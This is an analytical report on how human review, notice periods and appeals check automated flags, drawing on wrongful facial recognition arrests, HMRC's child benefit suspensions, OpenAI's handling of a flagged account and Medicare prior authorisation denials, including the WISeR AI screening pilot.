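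In Britain, police arrested the wrong man even though a person had checked the facial recognition match. In January 2026, they arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that they held him for nearly ten hours. Choudhury says the man in the security footage was noticeably younger and looked different apart from similar curly hair. Thames Valley Police say a human visual assessment was also a deciding factor, according to People of Color in Tech (2026).

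Choudhury's lawyer, Gould (2026), says in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the police ignored other warning signs. Choudhury lived far from the scene and had no convictions. His picture was more than four years old and was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

Comparing faces is a weak check on facial recognition because the software has already picked out people who look like the suspect. Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Detroit partly because a trained examiner chose him from hundreds of candidates. The examiner later described in detail how well his features matched. Witnesses have the same difficulty when police put a lookalike in a line-up. Alibis and bank records are better checks because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

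Automation bias is only one possible explanation for these arrests. It fits the cases in which police had contrary evidence and ignored it. An officer who never checks an alibi has no contrary evidence to ignore, and may be in a hurry or keen to close the case. The judge in Gatlin's case thought a detective had been overzealous. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau from the picture it received, but a bank investigator had sent police footage of the wrong customer. Checking the time of the transaction would have exposed that mistake.

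Eight cases cannot show how often officers miss a false match. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* gives a higher count, but any such list leaves out both the false matches that officers dropped and the arrests in which nobody disclosed the use of the software.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer can reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first on 199 participants. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's advice did, though people liked them less. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer,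 but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but how much this helps depends on how good their own judgement is.

Planted test cases have helped people spot rare targets, at least in the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to reduce missed targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into later stretches with few targets and no feedback. A deployer could give reviewers similar practice with known false flags, as long as a planted flag could never reach a police dispatcher.

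Time seems to matter too. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide. In their own experiment, participants who spent longer accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones. But nobody had assigned them the extra time, so they may have differed from the faster participants in other ways.

To test whether extra effort discourages disagreement, the researchers required half of the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more wrong figures, but their overall accuracy did not suffer because they also rejected fewer correct ones. If reviewers of flags had to fill in a form only when they cancelled one, accuracy could likewise stay the same while more of the errors fell on the people flagged.

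Paying for accuracy has not worked so far. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win $120, but neither incentive made a significant difference. These bonuses may have been too small for a fair test, but larger ones would not help people spot errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

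The evidence for bias training is weaker than its publicity suggests. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. In the paper itself, task order had some effect overall, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant.

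### Remedies that remain recommendations

Goulas and colleagues recommend training reviewers to question an AI's output, but they did not test such training. Megalokonomou and her co-authors are developing a programme of this kind for teachers. General instruction may not be enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, saw fifty example cases and passed a comprehension test, but still combined its predictions badly with their own.

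None of these experiments varied the number of cases per reviewer. Mackworth's results support short shifts, but they do not show how many flags a person can check properly in an hour. Agarwal and colleagues calculate, from experimental data rather than a hospital trial, that it would usually be better to give each X-ray either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist work with the AI's prediction. This would also cut the radiologists' workload.

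The experiments also do not account for whether a reviewer has the authority to disagree with the AI. A participant who rejects the AI's answer does not have to persuade a superior or explain a delay, and nobody can act on the answer anyway. A reviewer at work may spot a mistake and say nothing, or cancel the AI's flag and be ignored. Testing this would require a study inside a real organisation that tracks whether each disagreement changed what happened next.

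Detroit has adopted a stricter rule without such a test. When it settled with Williams for $300,000 in 2024, it agreed that officers must collect independent evidence against anyone identified by facial recognition before they seek an arrest warrant. The rule requires the check that police most often skipped, but many of the 15 departments that made uncorroborated arrests already had a similar rule. Detroit's will probably work better if whoever approves the warrant asks to see the evidence.

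## Which actions should wait until the check is finished?

Detroit now makes its officers collect independent evidence before they seek an arrest warrant. In 2025, when Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), looked for child benefit claimants who had moved abroad, it first stopped payments to almost 24,000 families and then asked them to prove that they still lived in the country. About 60% of the families turned out to be entitled to the money.

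The system matched two sets of records and did not use a machine-learning model, although the OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident. HMRC told auditors that its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend a payment, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

### How the payroll check disappeared

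Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so payments to a family that has emigrated can continue for years. To find such families, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office. The Home Office matched them with airline records and sent back the details of anyone who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

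Airlines supply these records before departure, so they include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also missed the return journeys of people who flew out and came home by ferry, or who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland.

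HMRC knew the data had gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked up each match in the payroll system, because someone with a continuing job in Britain had probably not emigrated. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and immediately suspended the payments in those cases.

Experienced staff were not available in time for the 2025 rollout, and HMRC thought the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operational staff decided at a workshop to move the check to the end of the process. An earlier assessment had called the risk of wrongly stopping payments "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. But the National Audit Office found no formal assessment of what dropping the check would do.

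In addition, travellers to most European countries now got a 14-page form with 73 questions, and the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned the longer search and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
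| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The timing of the payroll check cannot explain much of the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people the check cleared, whether before or after suspension. HMRC attributes the fall to letting claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain, a concession it made once problems emerged. The later payroll check was also simpler and more generous to claimants, and the five-year search introduced errors, such as claims for children born after the family's time abroad. HMRC also ended payments to families who never replied, so some of those counted as ineligible may have been entitled to the money. The two percentages therefore depend on more than how accurate the matching was.

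The timing of the check affected who lost money. In the pilot, the 527 people it cleared kept their payments, while the 5,327 it cleared in the rollout all lost theirs for a time. But even if HMRC had run the check first in the rollout, it would have suspended payments to another 8,829 eligible families. Immediate suspension therefore did more damage than dropping the check. In the pilot, 39% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended were also eligible, but HMRC judged the pilot a success and kept suspending payments immediately.

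The pilot could also have exposed the problem in Northern Ireland. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reports that 744 (90%) of the 826 people investigated there in the rollout were eligible. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate that the pilot had covered only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the fault. An error rate near 90% would stand out in 140 cases, but only if someone counted the Northern Ireland cases separately.

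### Why the published counts differ

The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* says that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This figure appears to be the 8,829 in the table, which excludes the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared after suspension. They also had their payments suspended without warning, so the total by that count was 14,156.

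The figure of about 17,000 comes from January 2026, when HMRC told members of parliament that it had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December. HMRC later found recording errors. It had wrongly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). HMRC revised its figure for the end of December to 12,800 people confirmed eligible.

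The best current figure is about 14,400 eligible families, which Marks gave for late July 2026, when only about 100 cases remained open. He put the number of ineligible claimants at about 9,300, or 39%.

### What a month's notice would have cost

HMRC could have sent the same letter and kept paying until the family had time to answer. It began doing this when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and those who don't reply get another month before it decides whether to end the benefit. HMRC also restored the payroll check, shortened the forms, added ferry and rail records, and at first capped new cases at 50 a week.

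Giving notice means paying some ineligible people for longer. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £195 a month. An extra month for 9,300 ineligible families would have cost about £1.8 million, roughly 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved. HMRC could have tried to recover some of that as an overpayment. It would also have had fewer angry callers among the more than 22,500 calls its staff handled about the rollout.

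HMRC harmed eligible families by stopping payments quickly and without notice. It backdated their payments, but in mid-November it had still not completed enquiries for about a quarter of them. Some families described suddenly losing income and being distressed at having to hand over bank statements or medical records. By April 2026, HMRC had paid compensation to 51 people, averaging about £63 each.

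Early results from the restart suggest that the scheme still finds ineligible claims when HMRC asks families first. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. The final share may well be higher, because families who have emigrated often do not reply and their cases close last. In the 2025 rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, but by February the figure was 41%. Marks's letter does not include the number of eligible families who still have payments suspended under the new process, which would be a better test of the change.

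### The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered how much checking a government owes people before it stops their payments. Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefit without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a wrong decision and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

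The judges did not write this as a formula, but it can serve as one. An action should wait for a check when:

Δ*r* × *L* > *K* + *D*

Δ*r* is how much the check lowers the chance that a flag leads to a wrongful action, and *L* is the harm such an action does. *K* is the cost of the check per flag, and *D* is the average cost of the delay per flag. This formula compares acting now with acting later, unlike the cost rule for thresholds, which compares acting with not acting. A high rate of ineligible claims among enquiries can therefore justify acting on a flag without justifying acting before the claimant can reply. HMRC nonetheless took the pilot's 61% rate as support for immediate suspension.

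In the child benefit case, 39% of flagged families were ineligible, so a month's notice would have cost an average of £76 per flag (39% of £195). The letter would have cost nothing extra, because HMRC sent one anyway. If every eligible family had replied in time, notice would have lowered the chance of a wrongful suspension by 61 percentage points, making it worthwhile if a wrongful suspension did more than about £125 of harm (£76 divided by 0.61). If only half had replied in time, that threshold would have been about £250.

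A well-paid family might barely notice a missed payment, but for a family behind on rent the harm could easily exceed £250. HMRC's average compensation of £63 is well below that, but HMRC paid only people who could show loss or distress, and its 51 payments are not a reliable measure of the harm to 14,400 families.

The payroll check is easier to justify. It could have cleared 22% of the flags without involving the claimant. HMRC had dropped it because the temporary staff were inexperienced, but within weeks of the first complaints it trained them to run a simplified version.

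The Court ruled against Eldridge, holding that he was not entitled to a full hearing before his disability benefits stopped, partly because the benefits did not depend on financial need and he could claim back pay if he won later. Justice Brennan objected in his dissent that Eldridge's family had since lost its home to foreclosure and had its furniture repossessed. But even Eldridge had received the agency's reasons in writing and a chance to answer before the payments stopped. The families in HMRC's rollout had less protection than he did under a procedure that the Court found needed little improvement.

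Notice also has to reach people. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule-based program called MiDAS to look for fraud. It sent questionnaires to suspected claimants, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could find fraud if they did not reply within ten days. The agency's nominal check before acting therefore consisted largely of waiting for replies to messages that many people never saw. The state then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the sum, and took money from wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. Michigan eventually agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

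### What can be undone, and what delay costs

Whether an action should wait depends on how much of its harm can be undone and on what happens during the wait if the flag is right. These considerations sometimes conflict.

| Action | Harm that nobody can undo | Cost of waiting if the flag is right | Sensible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a claimant for evidence | Some time and worry | Further overpayments | Act at once |
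| Suspend a benefit | Missed rent, debts, distress | Some weeks of payments, partly recoverable | Check first |
| Penalise a claimant for fraud | The same, and a damaged reputation | Usually little | Check first and hear the claimant |
| Lock a school's doors | Fright and lost lessons | Possibly lives | Act at once and check meanwhile |
| Send police to a school | Little, if they can still turn back | Possibly lives | Act and check at the same time |
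| Stop a student at gunpoint | Trauma, or a death | Possibly lives | Look at the evidence first |

Suspending someone's benefits is less reversible than it looks, because a later refund cannot undo an eviction or a missed meal. Some actions also become harder to undo as they go on. For example, a police dispatch is harder to call off as the car nears the school.

### When waiting is the greater danger

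Reviewers took two minutes to cancel the alert at Kenwood, and a gunman can kill several people in that time. A rule against any action before a review is finished could therefore lead to more deaths in a real attack.

The response can start before the review finishes, however, as long as the review is complete and any cancellation has reached the officers before they confront anyone. At Kenwood, the first patrol officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, so if police had set out as soon as the software raised the alert, the cancellation could have reached them on the way. Sending a car to every alert would be wasteful where reviewers dismiss nearly all of them, so this arrangement suits places with few false positives or a very quick first review.

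The decision is harder when the possible danger is months away. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered both banning the user and telling the police, but the company only banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

OpenAI's rule was to refer users to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), and it judged that the account did not meet that threshold. The company argued that too many referrals would also do harm, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and sharing conversations raises privacy concerns. Those worries are reasonable, given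 what happened to the students at Kenwood.

The reviewers did not all agree. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged managers to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Seal (2026) in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*. Lawsuits allege that investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. The lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, points out that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

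Knowing the outcome makes the decision look easier than it was. To judge the rule fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI declined to refer and how many of those users hurt anyone. But the imminence requirement was a weakness whatever those numbers are, because it required signs that an attack was close, and OpenAI became aware of the account eight months before the attack. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI has since changed its criteria to allow for people who don't mention a target, a method or a time, and says it would refer the same account today.

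The new criteria will produce more false positives. OpenAI reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Without figures on what the police found and did, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has moved its threshold too far or not far enough.

### Holding measures

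A step short of full action can often limit the danger while someone checks the warning. For a gun alert, staff could lock the doors and an officer could watch the camera feed. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, a company could ask a police threat-assessment team to compare a warning with what the police already know, which may include records that no chatbot company can see, and to visit the person only if the combined information justifies it. Sharing the warning would still expose a private conversation, so it needs strong grounds, but not as strong as those for sending armed officers to someone's home.

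OpenAI's ban on Van Rootselaar's account was a kind of holding measure, because it was quick and reversible. But it protected the company's service more than it protected the people of Tumbler Ridge. It did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

HMRC could likewise have described its suspensions in 2025 as temporary and reversible. But the suspension itself harmed families that needed the money, and it had no fixed end. A better holding measure harms the person flagged as little as possible and expires unless someone renews it for a stated reason. For example, HMRC could have been required to restore a suspended payment after 14 days unless a member of staff had reviewed the case and recorded evidence beyond the travel data. A backlog would then have cost HMRC money, giving it a reason to open only as many cases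 as its staff could handle. The drawback is that families who really had emigrated would have received some extra payments.

Britain's benefits department is starting a similar scheme, in which banks flag accounts that may break the eligibility rules. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* says that a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing. HMRC had a similar principle for travel data. The Home Office had warned that the data could not establish residency on its own, and an HMRC director told MPs that it should only start an enquiry. HMRC still stopped payments on the day each enquiry opened, because a suspension does not formally decide entitlement. A rule against deciding entitlement on a flag alone will not protect claimants unless it also covers suspensions.

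## What do appeals correct, and what do they miss?

A month's notice gives people a chance to correct a mistake before it costs them money. Once a decision has taken effect, they usually have to appeal. US health insurance has unusually detailed public figures on how often people appeal and how often they win. Its decisions combine human and automated steps, so the figures reflect the whole process rather than the accuracy of any AI model.

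### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Those who choose Medicare Advantage get their cover from private insurers, which require *prior authorisation*, or approval in advance, for many expensive treatments. A wrongful denial is a false positive, because the insurer has stopped a request it should have let through.

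Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers then wholly or partly changed 80.7% of the appealed decisions, a share known as the *overturn rate*.

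The insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, but only 11.5% of denials were appealed. They therefore reversed 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000, and upheld another 2.2% on appeal. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%, about 3.6 million denials. The 2024 figures include no test of whether those were right, so they don't show that about 80% of all denials were wrong.

If every appeal reached the correct result, the published numbers imply that the share of denials that deserved reversal could have been anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were sound, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Two invented examples, each with 1,000 denials and matching the 2024 rates, illustrate this range.

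| | Few denials are wrong | Most denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 807 |
| Who appeals | 72% of people wrongly denied, 2.5% of the rest | 11.5% of everyone |
| Appeals | 115 | 115 |
| Successful appeals | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong denials that stand | 37 | 714 |

The overturn rate would equal the error rate only if appealed cases were like the others, and they probably aren't. A doctor who is sure that a treatment meets the rules has more reason to spend an hour on an appeal than one who expected a refusal. That pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. But some people with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill, don't understand the denial letter or have a doctor with no time to help. The share of denials that are appealed also varies between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

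An appeal can reverse a decision that was correct given the information available at the time. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, a clearer form would help more than a better reviewer, though the patient has still had to wait.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS), examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It found that insurers had turned down some requests for lack of documents even though the records already in the file were sufficient. Other insurers had applied conditions of their own, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan.

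The inspector general's reviewers estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This estimate is much better evidence about denials in general than any overturn rate, because cases could enter the sample whether or not anyone appealed. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly 6% of all denials. If each reversal corrected one of the 13% that were wrong, appeals fixed a little under half of the errors. About 8% of the unappealed denials would then have been wrong, a tenth of the rate among appealed denials.

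That comparison is rough. Some appeals probably succeeded because of new documents. If so, appeals corrected fewer of the 13% than the comparison suggests. The sample of 250 also has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and a result from 2019 may not hold for later years.

A new audit could estimate what share of the 2024 denials that nobody appealed were wrong. If doctors checked 1,000 of them, chosen at random, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. According to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, Medicare already estimates its improper payments in a similar way. It reviews a random sample of claims in traditional Medicare, the part that the government runs itself, and puts improper payments there at 7.3% in 2026.

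The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which oversees Medicare Advantage, reviews a sample of the program's denials each year. HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* recommends that states regularly review samples of denials in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Publishing each insurer's annual error rate for unappealed denials would be more useful to patients than publishing another overturn rate.

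### Does outside review make insurers more careful?

New federal rules required insurers in more markets to publish their prior authorization figures for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans run by private companies, and the federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance.

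| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Automatic outside review if the insurer upholds a denial | Yes | No | No |
| Share of the market's members covered by the data | 69% | 54% | 74% |

The fall in the Medicare Advantage overturn rate, from 80.7% to 67%, may not be real. The 2024 figure pools appeals from all insurers, while the 2025 figure covers only six, leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by membership. Insurers also only had to publish percentages, not the number of appeals, so nobody can work out what share of all denials they reversed in 2025. An overturn rate of zero could mean that every appeal failed or that there were none.

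In Medicare Advantage, the first appeal goes to the insurer that issued the denial. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that insurers examine their denials more carefully at the first appeal because they know an independent reviewer may see the case, which would help explain the higher overturn rate.

The idea is plausible and consistent with the table, but nobody has isolated the effect. The three markets serve different patients and cover different treatments, and Medicare Advantage insurers may make more bad denials. One way to test it would be to introduce automatic review in some states' Medicaid plans before others, then compare the overturn rates and the error rates in random samples of denials.

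Automatic review spares the patient another step, whether or not it makes insurers more careful. In Medicaid, a patient who loses the first appeal has to ask for a state hearing. KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* reports that only 2% of upheld denials reached a hearing in 2019, perhaps because people did not know about the hearings or found the process too complicated.

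A low overturn rate is as hard to interpret as a high one, since it can result from careful first decisions or from careless review of appeals. The marketplace insurer Health Care Service Corporation overturned only 16% of appealed denials in 2025. In June 2024, insurers' overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. A range that wide is a good reason to audit the insurers at both ends.

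### Medicare's experiment with AI screening

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until 1 January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. In each state, a technology company uses AI and other software to screen requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. About 207,500 people in those states received at least one of the services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

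According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the software can approve requests, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. Whether the clinician catches the software's mistakes depends on automation bias and workload, as it does for other reviewers.

The payment terms give the companies a reason to deny requests. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), a company receives a percentage of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. CMS calculates the savings from what it paid for similar claims over the previous year. According to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, records released after a lawsuit show that the companies' share is up to 25%, and CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many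 claims as possible".

CMS set several rules to offset the companies' incentive to deny requests. It pays only once for repeated denials of the same treatment within 120 days, and companies bear the cost of handling resubmitted requests. It audits their decisions, cuts the pay of those that score badly and can remove them from the pilot. If a company denies a request and the doctor later wins an appeal, CMS takes the payment back.

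That last safeguard, the formal appeal, is weaker than it sounds because it applies only when the company refuses to pay for treatment already given. A doctor who disagrees with a denial can resubmit the request any number of times, but to appeal, the doctor must first treat the patient and risk never being paid. If the patient gives up, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its share.

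Appeals alone would do little to deter a company from wrongful denials. Nerve stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, so a 25% share would average $4,300 before adjustments. If doctors got one in ten wrongful denials reversed, the company would still keep an average of about $3,900 for each wrongful denial. The audits therefore have to provide most of the deterrence.

Early figures from Texas suggest that physicians approve many requests that initially fail. *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there won approval at first and 84% after a physician's review. The review approved about 58% of the requests that had initially failed (22 of every 38). These figures cover one state for a limited period and do not show how many of the remaining 16%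 deserved approval.

### Delays, and care that nobody asked for

Even a correct decision can come too late to spare the patient harm. WISeR companies are normally supposed to decide within three days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters by late February. Doctors in Washington State complained of blank or incomplete letters from Virtix Health.

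Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a shortened start-up period and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether patients lost necessary care.

Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* describes how a delay affected Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old in Washington State whose doctor recommended a steroid injection for severe back pain. Virtix denied the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the doctor first applied. Edgerly could not drive or leave the house in the meantime. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider refused while it was contesting the denial.

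His case would count as a success in a table of appeals. Maria Cantwell, who cites it, is a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot, and one case cannot show how common such delays are. But she also cites a survey of 16 hospitals in her state, which reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks.

Some patients never enter the statistics because their doctors do not submit a request, which leaves no decision to appeal. In the pilot's first six months, monthly steroid injections fell by 15% relative to other states, and other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers who measured the fall, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and appeals will not show this either.

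WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary funding law that kept WISeR running expires on 11 December. CMS has postponed two of the services. In Texas, doctors with an approval rate of at least 90% can now qualify for a year's exemption, according to APMA's *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026), a notice from a podiatrists' association.

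In a June letter, members of Congress asked CMS for each state's denial and appeal rates (Office of Representative Suzan DelBene, 2026). Two of the companies referred a reporter to CMS when asked similar questions, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms also make a very large number of decisions, often with software, but the stakes are usually lower than in medicine. Deleting a post may do its author little harm, though banning an account can cut a small business off from its customers.

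The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users appeal most of these decisions. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. A user who loses can turn to a certified outside body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

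The European route has stronger rules on disclosing automation than Medicare Advantage, but its final stage is weaker. Medicare Advantage cases go to an outside body automatically, while European users have to take their cases to one themselves. If they behave like Medicaid patients, few will do so.

The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and indicators of how often their automated moderation is wrong. The error indicators are potentially the most useful, because a platform can measure them on a random sample that includes posts whose authors never complained. A platform's overturn rate, like an insurer's, covers only the decisions that people appealed.

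### What makes an appeal work

People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. In Arizona, patients and doctors waiting for Zyter's letters could not contest a denial they had not received. Many people never saw the messages from Michigan's MiDAS program either. A deployer should check how many people open its letters, as well as how many letters it sends.

A denial letter needs to give reasons specific enough to answer. A doctor can do little with "not medically necessary" but can respond to "no record of six weeks of physiotherapy" by sending the record. Specific reasons also show when the insurer has overlooked a document already in the file. If software contributed to the decision, the person affected needs to know which facts it relied on, because the only error may be a wrong date or a mistaken identity.

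The person who decides an appeal should not have made the first decision or stand to gain from upholding it. As in any second check, they should also look at the evidence before seeing the earlier conclusion. An insurer can assign appeals to staff who did not make the first decision, but those staff are not fully disinterested, since they work for a company that saves money on denials. Automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage partly makes up for this.

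The deadline for deciding an appeal has to fall before the harm occurs. A patient leaving hospital may need a place in a nursing facility within days, so a favourable ruling a month later does little good. Someone disputing a small repayment can wait longer. If no appeal can be decided in time, the organisation should delay acting, as HMRC does with its month of notice.

Appeals improve later first decisions only if someone uses the results to correct how those decisions are made. Medicare Advantage insurers seem to have done this poorly. The inspector general found that they overturned about 75% of appealed denials in 2014–16, and KFF found rates above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024. If insurers had learned from their reversals, they would probably have stopped issuing the denials that were easiest to overturn, and the rate would have fallen.

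In June 2024, patients and doctors appealed 18% of denials for admission to a skilled nursing facility and won 95% of those appeals, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. They won 97% of appeals against denials by naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of all the requests. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves.

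A reversal rate that high should prompt an investigation without waiting for more appeals. The insurer could require a second clinician to approve every further denial of that kind, and reopen recent uncontested ones. To spot such patterns, CMS would need records of each request, including the type of service and the contractor. The inspector general has recommended collecting these records, but CMS has not yet done so.

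### Who pays for the mistake?

A common objection to relying on appeals is that the people harmed by an organisation's mistake have to get it corrected. A patient or claimant has to notice the mistake, gather evidence and wait. People who are ill, poor or unused to official letters are likely to find this hardest, so the errors that remain may mainly affect them.

The evidence supports much of this. Patients faced a delay in each of the roughly 380,000 denials that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed in 2024, and hospitals in Washington State said in the survey that they had added staff to handle prior authorisation. An insurer also saves money on any wrongful denial that nobody contests, so a difficult appeal process can be profitable even if every appeal is decided fairly.

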